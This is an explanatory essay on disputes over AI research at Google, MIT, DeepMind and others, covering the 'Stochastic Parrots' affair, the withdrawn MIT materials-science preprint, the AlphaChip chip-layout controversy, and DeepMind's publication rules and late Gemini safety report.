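Evidence from other papers suggests that Google did not enforce the two-week rule. Google Walkout for Real Change, a group of employees that had organised protests in 2018, published figures from internal reviews. Vice reported that, according to these figures, most approvals came right before the deadline and 41 per cent came after it. The group supported Gebru, and nobody outside Google could check how the group had collected the data. Still, Google could easily have published its own figures if these were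 wrong. Gebru also said that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that in two months they had only asked for updates.

Sending a paper to internal review late is a poor reason to withdraw it. Google's reviewers were still reading the paper after the authors had submitted it to the conference, but the conference's own reviewers had yet to decide on it, and authors can normally revise a paper before it appears.

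Dean also objected that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models without mentioning later work on making them more efficient, and discussed bias without mentioning recent work on reducing it. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) examined the submitted draft, which had 128 references. Some were to research on shrinking models and measuring their bias, and the authors argued that such efforts had not gone far enough. Bender said she was open to adding more references.

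Dean had a point about bias. Even the published version covers finding bias and choosing better training text far more thoroughly than correcting an already trained model. A reviewer could reasonably ask for another page on that. But authors usually just add missing citations when a reviewer complains about them. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Critics later alleged that Google had been more lenient with a flattering paper on chip design.

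Google also passed up the chance to get the paper it wanted. Gebru had asked what to change, and by her account nobody told her. Google later told Simonite that managers were guarded about their feedback because they feared she would spread it around the company. That may be true, and her email to the mailing list would have confirmed their fears, but it doesn't explain why they could not send her a list of missing references. The internal document defended Google's products by claiming they avoided all these problems, which suggests that commercial reputation played a part. One employee familiar with the review process said resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with rival ethics teams inside Google. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why.

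### The disputed emissions figure

The paper did contain a number that was badly wrong. Strubell and colleagues, working from outside Google, had estimated that the company's search for a design called Evolved Transformer emitted 284 tonnes. This was a "neural architecture search", in which a program trains thousands of candidate models to find a better design. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) put the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Most of them worked at Google, and they included Dean and the researchers who had run the search.

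Strubell's estimate multiplies four quantities:

emissions = chips per model × training steps × hours per step × emissions per chip-hour

The search took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed that every candidate was a full-size model, which needed eight chips and 0.00028 hours per step. That comes to about 2.19 million chip-hours. At roughly 0.13 kilograms of carbon dioxide per chip-hour, the total is 284 tonnes. To save money, Google had actually searched with a smaller model and fed it an eighth as much text at each step, so each step needed only one chip and 0.00012 hours.

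| | Strubell's assumptions | Smaller model, same chips | Google's own chips and data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per model | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Chip-hours | 2.19 million | about 117,000 | about 32,600 |
| Emissions | 284 tonnes | 15.2 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |

Anyone can check the correction from 284 to 15.2 tonnes, because the details are in the published paper on the search, though Patterson and colleagues admit that these details were scattered across several subsections and easy to miss. The correction from 15.2 to 3.2 depends mostly on Google's measurements of its own hardware, which outsiders have to take on trust. The figure fell because Google's chips did more work per unit of electricity and its data centre wasted less power on cooling and other overheads. The electricity supply in Georgia, where Google ran the search, was about as carbon-intensive as the US average, so cleaner electricity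 does not explain the drop.

Readers could also mistake the emissions from the search for those from training a model. Google searched once, and anybody could then reuse the design. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, calculated that training a medium-sized Evolved Transformer emitted only 2.4 kilograms. Bender and colleagues mentioned the search, but they described the 284 tonnes as the emissions of a "training procedure", which makes this mistake easier. Google later used the new design to train the chatbot Meena, which saved about 48 tonnes of emissions, some 15 times what the search had emitted.

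An error of this size needed correcting, but it did not justify withdrawal. Replacing one figure and adding a sentence to explain the search, all within one of the paper's eight sections, would have fixed it. The paper's argument about energy would still have held, because Patterson and colleagues also estimated that training GPT-3, the kind of model the paper was about, had emitted 552 tonnes. That is nearly twice the mistaken figure. Whether it is a lot is a separate question, and Patterson and colleagues compared it to three return flights of a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York.

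The authors could not have cited the correction, which came out in April 2021, a month after their paper. But Google already had the necessary data, and five of the authors worked there when they submitted the draft. They could have asked the colleagues who ran the search. An internal reviewer who knew the true number could also have supplied it, which is the sort of help a company's review is well placed to give. In his email, Dean complained that the paper neglected research on efficiency but did not mention the mistake.

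Withdrawing the paper would have done little to stop the error from spreading. By 2022 more than 1,000 papers had cited Strubell's study for the emissions of AI models. Patterson and colleagues said it was understandable that others, including Bender's team, had repeated an estimate made without access to internal information, and urged developers to publish their energy use. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of the subject, still gave the 284-tonne figure when describing earlier work and noted that researchers had no single accepted method for estimating emissions.

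### The review of "sensitive topics"

Three weeks after Gebru's departure, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics" during 2020, beyond its standard review for trade secrets. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before examining Google's services for bias. The sensitive topics also included China, Israel, religion, location data and the oil industry, according to a summary by The Verge Today (2020).

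Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers who had written a study on content recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The researchers then removed all references to Google's products, including an earlier draft's mention of YouTube, which Google owns.

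Dean replied publicly for Google. He said the company supported research on AI ethics and was improving its paper reviews, because too many checks could become cumbersome. He also said that Gebru's paper dwelt on harms without discussing efforts to address them. Reuters could not determine whether her paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

A company has fair reasons to have lawyers read a paper about sensitive subjects such as people's location data. A request for a positive tone is harder to defend, because it changes what readers conclude without correcting anything. Removing a product's name can do more damage. If a study of recommendation systems does not name YouTube, YouTube's users cannot tell that it concerns them. Nicholas Carlini objected to similar changes to the paper on extracting training data. In an email quoted by Simonite, he likened the lawyers' edits to "Big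 Brother stepping in" and said they had played down the problem and deleted references to Google's technology.

### Protests, departures and a new institute

By 4 December, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a protest letter, MIT Technology Review reported. The letter eventually drew about 2,700 employees and more than 4,300 academics and other supporters. Google declined to comment on it, according to Fortune (2020). Some outside scientists refused to review Google's AI papers for conferences, VentureBeat (2020) reported. They had some leverage, because AI research conferences depend on volunteer reviewers and Google contributed the most papers. Nine Democratic members of Congress wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to ask about the company's commitment to preventing harm from AI.

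Gebru's team demanded an apology and her reinstatement, but Google did not take her back. According to sources inside Google, Mitchell wrote a script to search her own work email for notes about incidents she considered discriminatory. The company suspended her on 20 January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential, business-sensitive documents. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Both explanations could be true, since copying files can break a security rule even if the files are evidence of mistreatment, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against a critic.

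Other staff also left Google. David Baker, a director who had worked there for 16 years, resigned over Gebru's treatment, and AI News (2021) reported further departures in February. Bengio, who had managed both women, left after 14 years and joined Apple.

FAccT's organisers removed Google as a sponsor. Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario turned down a $60,000 Google grant, which he had applied for in December 2020 partly because he thought the Ethical AI team showed how well researchers could work inside a company. Mitchell had made a similar argument when she tried to save the paper, telling executives that publishing it would show that Google could police itself. Dean admitted in May 2021 that the company had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

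Google finished an internal investigation of the affair in February 2021 but did not say that it had been wrong to stop the paper. Dean apologized that the company had not handled Gebru's departure "with more sensitivity". He announced changes to how Google handles some employees' departures, and the company began to consider progress on diversity in executives' performance reviews. It put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. Dean also promised researchers firmer guidance on the company's research priorities. A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. These changes might make the rules more predictable, but they also give more people a chance to object. Google DeepMind, which later absorbed Google Brain, tightened its publication rules again in 2025.

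In April 2021, founding editors of a new journal on AI ethics proposed that authors from industry disclose who had vetted their work and how, so that readers would at least know if a company's lawyers had edited a paper.

On 2 December 2021, exactly a year after leaving Google, Gebru launched the independent Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR). She wanted researchers to have an alternative to being paid by the US Department of Defense or Google. DAIR studies the effects of AI on marginalised groups, particularly in Africa and among African immigrants in the United States. One of its first projects used satellite images of South African townships to study the legacy of apartheid. Researchers at an independent institute can publish without a company's approval, but they cannot see a company's internal data, such as the measurements that corrected Strubell's estimate.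 In September 2026 Gebru was among the winners of the Right Livelihood Award, an international prize.

### How the warnings have fared

The paper's warnings about bias and undocumented data have held up well. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues tested eight models that developers had trained to behave acceptably. When asked to associate words, the models still linked social groups with stereotypes, including those about race and gender. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave AI developers an average of 40 points out of 100 for openness and found them especially secretive about their training data. Bender and colleagues had warned that data sets would become too large to document, and commercial secrecy has since become another obstacle.

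The record on energy is mixed. Patterson and colleagues were right that efficiency would keep improving, and a single task now takes much less electricity than it would have on older equipment. But people run far more tasks. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and projected about 945 by 2030. Those figures include ordinary computing and don't separate training AI from using it, so they can't be used to test Patterson's prediction that emissions from training would shrink. They do support the broader concern in "Stochastic Parrots" about the resources that ever larger systems consume.

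The argument about misdirected research looks much weaker. Bender and colleagues doubted that bigger models and higher test scores would lead to general language abilities, but developers have since extended the same approach to build systems that do difficult work, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which has found long-hidden software flaws. The approach was clearly not a dead end, though the complaint about lost opportunities is impossible to test because nobody knows what the same money would have achieved if spent on other methods.

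"Haphazardly stitching" is also a poor description of current models. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. The model had settled on a possible rhyme before starting the second line, and when the researchers suppressed that word, it wrote a line that led to a different one. Bender and colleagues could reply that planning a rhyme is still manipulation of form, and that meaning requires an intention to communicate. If they define meaning that way, experiments on a model's internal workings probably wouldn't change their minds. They were also writing about models trained only to predict text, whereas developers now train models further to follow instructions and prefer accurate answers. Their warning to readers doesn't depend on the definition, because a fluent answer can be false whether or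 not the model understands it.

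## Withdrawal over doubtful results: the MIT preprint and Google's chip-design paper

Google had weak grounds for asking Gebru's team to withdraw its paper, because the team could have fixed the faults Google named. Revision cannot fix a paper whose data may not exist, which is roughly why the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked arXiv in May 2025 to withdraw a former student's study of AI. The withdrawal served as a warning to other researchers not to rely on the study. Google, by contrast, kept relevant evidence out of the scientific record in 2022, when it refused to let employees publish a rebuttal of its own celebrated paper on chip design.

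### A study of 1,018 scientists

Aidan Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student in economics at MIT when his paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), began circulating in November 2024. He posted it on arXiv on 24 December. He reported that a large, unnamed US company had given 1,018 laboratory scientists an AI tool for inventing materials. He wrote that the company had randomised the tool's introduction, which would let him separate its effects from other differences between scientists.

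According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials, patent filings rose by 39 per cent and product innovation rose by 17 per cent. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third hardly benefited, and that some 82 per cent of the scientists said they enjoyed their work less.

David Autor and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, both prominent MIT economists, praised the work. A witness cited it to Congress within weeks, according to Dugan and Lahart's Wall Street Journal investigation, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (2025). The findings didn't fit either professor's expectations, since Autor had hoped AI would narrow the gap between experts and everyone else, and Acemoglu had doubted it would do much for productivity.

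Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, emailed Autor and Acemoglu on 5 January 2025, questioning the paper's integrity. He thought the tool sounded too good for its supposed date. He also knew of only two US materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. On 31 January Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization about the web address corningresearch.com, which Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered. Anyone who controls such an address can send emails that seem to come from the company. The two professors took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February.

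### MIT's request and arXiv's rule

MIT announced on 16 May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) includes its letter to arXiv. MIT had told Toner-Rodgers to withdraw the paper, but he had not done so. MIT understood that only authors could submit a withdrawal request, so it asked arXiv to withdraw the paper itself.

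The rules in *Withdrawing an article* require authors to file withdrawal requests from their own accounts. This protects researchers from their institutions, because an employer that dislikes a paper can press the authors to withdraw it, as Google pressed Gebru, but cannot file the request for them. The rule also allows authors to leave an untrustworthy paper up.

arXiv has another route for such cases, because its staff may withdraw a paper that breaks its policies. MIT's letter pointed towards that route by suggesting that the paper might violate arXiv's code of conduct. arXiv's administrators marked the paper as withdrawn on 20 May, four days after MIT's statement. As after any arXiv withdrawal, the original version stays available, so readers can judge the accusations against what Toner-Rodgers wrote.

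MIT also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where he had submitted the paper. According to his website, the journal had invited him to revise it, which is well short of acceptance. The journal has not published the paper, so it had no article to retract.

### What MIT's confidentiality cost

MIT did not say what was wrong with the data, citing student privacy laws and its own policy. Acemoglu and Autor gave the same explanation in a joint statement. Confidential inquiries protect students from false accusations, and MIT could not reasonably announce a conclusion before reaching one. But the public heard nothing for about three months after the review began, and people kept using the paper. Toner-Rodgers presented it at a materials-science workshop on 5 March. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the Congressional Research Service referred to it in an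 official publication on 27 March, and the European Central Bank did so on 1 April.

A short, neutral warning in February might have prevented some of this. arXiv can note a concern in a paper's comments field without withdrawing the paper, much as a journal can issue an expression of concern. The warning would have embarrassed Toner-Rodgers if MIT had cleared him, though less than a public accusation would have.

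In May, readers could find reasons for the doubts only on a blog. Ben Shindel, who has a background in materials science, published *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* on the day of MIT's statement. He doubted that any US company had a thousand scientists searching for materials as different as metal alloys and biomaterials, or that a company would run a huge experiment on its staff and then give the results anonymously to a first-year student. Nearly every result was clear and statistically significant, which is rare in research on real workplaces.

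Shindel's most useful objection was technical. Toner-Rodgers claimed to have measured how much each new material resembled known ones by comparing the positions of their atoms, and he put very different classes of material on one scale. Shindel argued that a new alloy and a new polymer would need separate scales, or a sophisticated correction that the paper never mentioned. The resulting graph also looked strikingly like one in a drug study that Toner-Rodgers had cited. These objections don't prove that he invented the data, but other materials scientists can assess them, whereas they could only accept or reject MIT's verdict.

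Toner-Rodgers gave a different explanation in a WhatsApp message to other students in May. He said that he had real data from a company that later wanted to pull out, and that he had faked an agreement to use the data. If that is true, he lied about permission, but the results might still be correct. MIT's statement doesn't distinguish between faked data and faked permission, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether AI helps scientists.

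The later evidence makes his story hard to believe. Corning and 3M told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or shared data with him. The reporters also compared his April and September 2024 drafts. The number of teams the scientists worked in fell from 421 to 221, and the share of idea generation he attributed to AI fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57 per cent. The loss of 200 teams needs an explanation, even though researchers often revise figures as they clean their data. MIT might have spared readers six months of uncertainty by saying whether any company had confirmed supplying the data, if privacy law allowed even that.

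### Google's claim about chip layouts

A computer chip contains large components, such as blocks of memory, and millions of tiny cells, all joined by wires. Engineers must decide where to put the large components, a task called floorplanning. Good positions shorten the wires, which generally makes the chip faster and saves power.

Google researchers led by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini reported in *Nature* in June 2021 that AI could lay out chips better than people. Jeff Dean, who had objected to "Stochastic Parrots" for omitting relevant research, was a co-author. Their program used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. It placed one component at a time and received a single score when the layout was finished, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The researchers first let it practise for 48 hours on 20 sections of Google's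 own chips, then tested it on others. They said that, not counting the practice, it could produce a layout in under six hours that matched or beat those by human experts. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

### What Google's internal critics found

Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google manager with a doctorate in computer science and expertise in automated chip design, was responsible for assessing whether the company could sell the method. His *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) gives one side of a lawsuit, though it quotes internal emails at length.

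Chatterjee objected first to Google's comparison of its method with commercial software. Google's researchers cite a blind test from May 2020 in which their method beat one commercial tool by 13 designs to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Chatterjee appears to be describing the same test when he says that Google's method won on 13 designs out of 20. According to him, those wins came from eight different versions of the method, adjusted for particular designs, while the commercial tools ran on default settings. He also says that about a third of one tool's runs failed, which would be roughly seven designs out of 20, and that the team recorded these as losses for the tool.

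His team then compared Google's method with simulated annealing, a much older technique that makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, but fewer as it goes on. In October 2020 the team reported to Dean and others that annealing reliably did better than reinforcement learning. A further study in March 2021, meant to reconcile the two teams, found the methods about equal on most designs and annealing better on crowded ones. Annealing was also faster and did not need Google's specialised AI chips. A member of the AlphaChip team repeated the experiments and, according to Chatterjee, got consistent results.

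Chatterjee went further and alleged fraud. Google was negotiating a possible $120 million cloud-computing deal with a chip-software company, and he feared the company would sign because it believed Google had a revolutionary technology. He quotes an email in which Goldie wrote that the team had no evidence either way about whether the method worked beyond Google's AI chips, so it seemed safest to make no claim. Chatterjee read this as concealment, but it could also be ordinary caution. Eli Collins, a Google vice president, wrote that he saw no cheating, only researchers who were excited about early results and perhaps hyped them. Megan Kacholia endorsed his message in November 2020, the month she told Gebru to withdraw her paper.

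Google submitted the chip paper to *Nature* that same month, and Chatterjee alleges that it skipped its usual publication review. If he is right, Google exempted a flattering paper from review while faulting Gebru's team for allowing too little time for one.

### The refusal and the dismissal

Chatterjee, several colleagues and some outside scientists wrote up the contrary results in "Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Design". They reported that RePlAce, an academic program, produced layouts with 26 per cent better wire length than Google's method while using about 100,000 times less computation. Annealing, run for six hours, also outperformed Google's method, even when that method had been pre-trained for 48 hours. They suggested that Google's program did worse because it placed components on a coarse grid, which could push small ones needlessly far apart.

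In February 2022, a Google committee refused permission to publish the draft. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, quote its finding that the experiments did not support the draft's claims. Another Google team had reproduced the *Nature* results, which made the committee doubt the draft's much worse figures for the same method. Goldie and colleagues had also given the committee short scripts that, they say, produced far better results and beat annealing.

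This is a much better reason than the ones Google gave Gebru, because it concerns whether the central result is correct. It would have justified sending the draft back with the scripts attached. It is less convincing as a reason never to publish the work, since outsiders could have run the scripts and decided for themselves. Chatterjee also alleges that people who reported to Dean chaired the committee. Dean co-wrote the paper being criticized, so outsiders would find it hard to trust even a fair decision by his subordinates.

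Amir Yazdanbakhsh, one of the researchers behind the internal comparison, had asked colleagues to leave his name off it. According to an email in the complaint, he feared retaliation because his manager had co-written the *Nature* paper. He later asked them to restore his name.

Google gave Chatterjee a written warning in April 2021 for raising concerns unprofessionally, including "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct", and fired him in March 2022. He says the firing followed his threat to take the matter to the chief executive and the board. Goldie and colleagues say he admitted to a company investigator that he had no evidence of fraud, but he denies making that admission. He sued in May 2022, and a judge later refused Google's request to throw out the case, ruling that his allegations, if true, could amount to unlawful retaliation. The ruling did not settle whether anybody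 had committed fraud or which layout method was better.

Somebody leaked the rebuttal after he left. Goldie and colleagues have since dismissed it as an unpublished document with no author list, although it was unpublished because Google had refused permission.

### Tests outside Google

Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, spent about a year rebuilding Google's method and published its first results in 2023, finding that the method did not outperform existing techniques. Goldie and colleagues objected that the group had skipped the practice stage and stopped training too early. They also objected that it had used 26 programs to gather experience instead of Google's 512, 8 graphics processors instead of 16, and test designs based on older manufacturing technology. These are serious objections, particularly the first, because learning from earlier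 designs is supposed to be the method's main advantage.

The group answered many of them. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, later revised) used Google's newer released software, tested fine-tuning and added designs for modern chips. The group's later figures compare how much wire each layout needed once software had connected everything:

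| Public design | Google's method compared with a commercial tool | With annealing | With RePlAce | With human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 15% more wire | 17% more | 9% less | 1% less |
| BlackParrot | 44% more | 15% more | 23% more | 28% more |
| MemPool | 9% more | 3% less | 1% less | 4% more |

On these designs, Google's method sometimes beat annealing, RePlAce or people, but it never beat the commercial tool. These results fall well short of "superhuman", but they don't rule out better results on Google's own chips after practice on the company's own designs, which outsiders don't have. Cheng and colleagues list the practice stage and the method's performance on larger designs as unresolved.

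Other critics add less independent evidence than a reader might expect from their number. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reports a comparison by Patrick Madden of Binghamton University across 18 chips, in which Google's method needed 35 per cent more wire than RePlAce, a rival method whose senior author is Kahng. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, calculated that Google's method took 32 hours where a commercial tool took three minutes. Madden and Markov both relied on the San Diego group's work. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing software. According to Goldie and colleagues, he helped write the leaked rebuttal and then reviewed it as separate evidence without disclosing his part in it. The publisher of his critique has since attached an expression of concern while it investigates.

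### *Nature*'s investigation and Google's defence

In September 2023, *Nature* stated in a note added to Google's paper that it was investigating the performance claims. Kahng, who had reviewed the paper for the journal, retracted his favourable accompanying commentary because new information about Google's methods had changed his assessment. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* also describes these events.

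The investigation ended in Google's favour in April 2024, after a second round of peer review. Goldie and colleagues quote the journal as finding "little that actually needs correcting". In September *Nature* removed its note and published an addendum in which the authors supplied missing details of their method. Google also released a version of the program that had already been trained on chip designs. The journal did not publicly explain why it had removed the note, so readers did not learn how the reviewers had answered the critics.

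Google's strongest evidence is that it uses the layouts. Its engineers adopted 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of its AI chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the third. Goldie and colleagues point out that those engineers had no reason to harm a multibillion-dollar product to make a research paper look good, and that they took a long time to trust the method. This is good evidence that the layouts work and that the engineers found them useful, but it cannot show that a commercial tool would have done worse on the same designs. Google has not published that comparison, and Goldie and colleagues say that software licences forbid publishing it. Licences would not stop Google from publishing results against annealing and RePlAce on public designs, but it declined to supply them when Communications of the ACM asked and still had not published any by 2026.

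The *Nature* paper remains the easier source to cite. In 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* presented AlphaChip as evidence that reinforcement learning is used in the field, citing the *Nature* paper and a Google DeepMind post.

### Reasons, checks and a hearing

Google gave a more specific reason than MIT, which asked readers to trust its judgement. Google said the rebuttal's figures for reinforcement learning were wrong, a claim other engineers could have tested. MIT still made the better decision, because it withdrew support from a study that no outsider could verify. Google blocked a rebuttal that used public designs, so outsiders could have verified it at least in part, though the main results in *Nature* came from designs that Google keeps secret.

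The critics also fared differently. Elkan had no connection with MIT, but his email started an inquiry that reached the disciplinary committee within about a month. Chatterjee got some hearing, including a joint study and a committee, but he was challenging a paper by the head of his own division, and he lost his job. Any defence Toner-Rodgers made to the committee is confidential.

The chip dispute carried none of the usual dangers of disclosure, because a comparison of wire lengths can't help anyone carry out an attack. Google could have let its employees post the rebuttal and Goldie and Mirhoseini post a reply with their scripts. It could still settle much of the argument by running its own fully trained program on the San Diego group's public designs. One of these is a modern version of Ariane, so Google couldn't dismiss the result because the chips were outdated.

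## Findings that stayed unpublished at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the US standards institute

Outsiders could judge Google's objections to "Stochastic Parrots" and to the chip-design rebuttal because both papers became public. In 2025 journalists reported disputes over research at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most of that research has not been made public, so readers have to rely on what employees and participants told reporters, often anonymously, and on the organisations' replies.

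### Google DeepMind's publication rules

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Managers could hold strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for up to six months, and *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that authors needed several approvals. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, managers refused to release some papers at all, including papers that revealed sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, or compared it unfavourably with competitors.

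The six-month embargo is ordinary commercial secrecy, and Google has an obvious reason to want it. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, a design for language models that OpenAI then used for GPT-2 and ChatGPT. An embargo slows other scientists down, but a six-month delay in learning how to train a model more cheaply rarely harms anyone. DeepMind defended this part of the policy openly, telling the Financial Times that it was still committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

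Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the rules ended an era of openness. She doubted that DeepMind would release another project like AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, as readily as before. The embargo applied to generative AI, so it might not have delayed AlphaFold. Still, medical researchers could lose a good deal from such a delay, and people reviewing papers to protect Google's competitive position may not consider that loss.

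Commercial secrecy is a poor reason to withhold unflattering comparisons. Anyone can use Gemini and ChatGPT, so OpenAI could run the same tests itself and would learn no secret from DeepMind's results. Withholding them deprives customers of information they could use to choose between the products, and researchers may see only the comparisons that Gemini won. A manager could reasonably reject a particular comparison, for instance because the tests were badly chosen, but the scientists described a general reluctance, and outsiders cannot check the quality of unpublished papers.

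A more serious allegation was that DeepMind had blocked a paper on security weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile to OpenAI. *Shifting Tides*, a post on Joshua Berkowitz's blog, also relays DeepMind's response that it follows responsible disclosure, another name for coordinated disclosure.

The allegation and the answer could both be true, because DeepMind could require its researchers to report a flaw privately and still refuse to let them publish after the repair. The most important question is whether anyone told OpenAI. If OpenAI was told and fixed ChatGPT, its users lost little, though engineers at other companies never learned to look for the same flaw. If nobody told OpenAI, DeepMind spared it some embarrassment but left ChatGPT's users exposed.

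Google Cloud, the part of the company that rents out computing power, has been more willing to discuss competitors' flaws. It published an account of how its security researchers found and fixed flaws in Vertex AI, its service for building AI systems, then discovered similar flaws at another large cloud provider and reported them through that provider's usual procedure. The account did not name the provider. DeepMind could likewise have asked for ChatGPT's name to be removed from the paper about it. The paper would then have looked less hostile and still alerted other engineers. But as with the Google study that dropped YouTube's name, ChatGPT users would not have known that the paper concerned them.

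Nicholas Carlini, the security researcher who objected to Google's edits to his paper in 2020, made a similar complaint under his own name. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he announced on 5 March that he was leaving DeepMind after seven years. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through, regardless of the rules. He thought that research on security flaws should be open by default, and that scientific papers should contain no public-relations "puff" or legalistic hedging. He blamed DeepMind's leaders and praised his colleagues and immediate managers.

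Carlini's account is better evidence than an anonymous quotation because he had first-hand experience and readers know who he is. He kept publishing throughout, which shows that a long list of publications can mislead readers about whether a lab obstructs research. But he deliberately left out the details of his complaints, so his post doesn't show which papers DeepMind obstructed or why. He was also moving to a competitor, Anthropic, and admitted that it had given him assurances about his research that other people might not get.

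Carlini approved of Anthropic's policy on what to publish. As he understood it, the company kept its training methods and product designs secret but published its safety research, because everyone needs AI to be safe and nobody yet knows how to make it safe. Under that policy, DeepMind could have kept its embargo on commercially valuable techniques and still released the paper on ChatGPT. The boundary isn't always clear, though, because a paper on a safety flaw can also reveal trade secrets.

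### DeepMind's rules in 2026

DeepMind's current publication rules are hard to establish from outside. In August, Fortune (2026) still relied on the Financial Times's April 2025 description of a tougher review and a six-month embargo. The laboratory continues to publish. Google DeepMind's *Publications* lists papers up to 29 November 2026, including two from September, one on backdoors that can steal data and one on economic policy for highly capable AI.

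The September security paper is evidence that DeepMind does not now block all work on vulnerabilities. It doesn't show whether DeepMind would approve a paper about a competitor's product, and a list of published papers cannot show which ones were withheld. DeepMind could clear up much of this without revealing secrets by reporting how many papers its reviewers approved, delayed and refused each year. Former employees could also say more, although IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reported in November 2026 that some of DeepMind's British researchers have contracts that forbid them from ever criticising Google.

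DeepMind may have lost staff because of the rules. An anonymous scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish ruins a researcher's career, and some people reportedly left for that reason. Zeki, which tracks where AI specialists work, found that 25 per cent of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Fortune reports that Zeki's researchers thought the tighter rules might have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's questions about the findings.

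Zeki could show only that the departures and the new rules came at about the same time, and researchers also change jobs for money or more interesting work. If the rules did drive people out, they partly defeated their own purpose, because 60 per cent of the leavers took their knowledge to three direct competitors. According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, many staff at leading laboratories think secrecy hardly slows progress because people move between companies so quickly. Hassabis, who led DeepMind when it tightened its rules, thought secrecy did affect progress.

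### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

DeepMind was also late with a document that Google had promised to publish. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks and to disclose whether outside organisations, such as government institutes, had helped test the models.

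Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as a "preview". It said the model beat competitors by "meaningful margins" on industry tests, but at the time it published no model card, which explains how a developer built and tested a model. Google published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that one specialist in AI governance called the short card "meager" and "worrisome".

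In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its promise. They complained that the card contained nothing substantial about outside testing and that Google had refused to confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part. DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments, and that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. This answered one of the lawmakers' questions, about five months after the release. DeepMind gave no dates for the tests, which matter because a test that ends after a release can't influence the decision to release the model.

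Google and the lawmakers disagreed partly about what counts as a release. Google had said in May that it would publish a detailed report with the final version. That makes some sense because a developer may change a preview and make a long report out of date. The lawmakers wanted Google to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it. Their definition is better for a safety promise, because people can misuse even a preview, or be harmed by it, as soon as they have access. Google could have published a short card on the first day and a full report later.

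Nolan notes that Meta's card for its Llama 4 model was about as brief as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a "frontier" model because the company's reasoning models did better on many tests.

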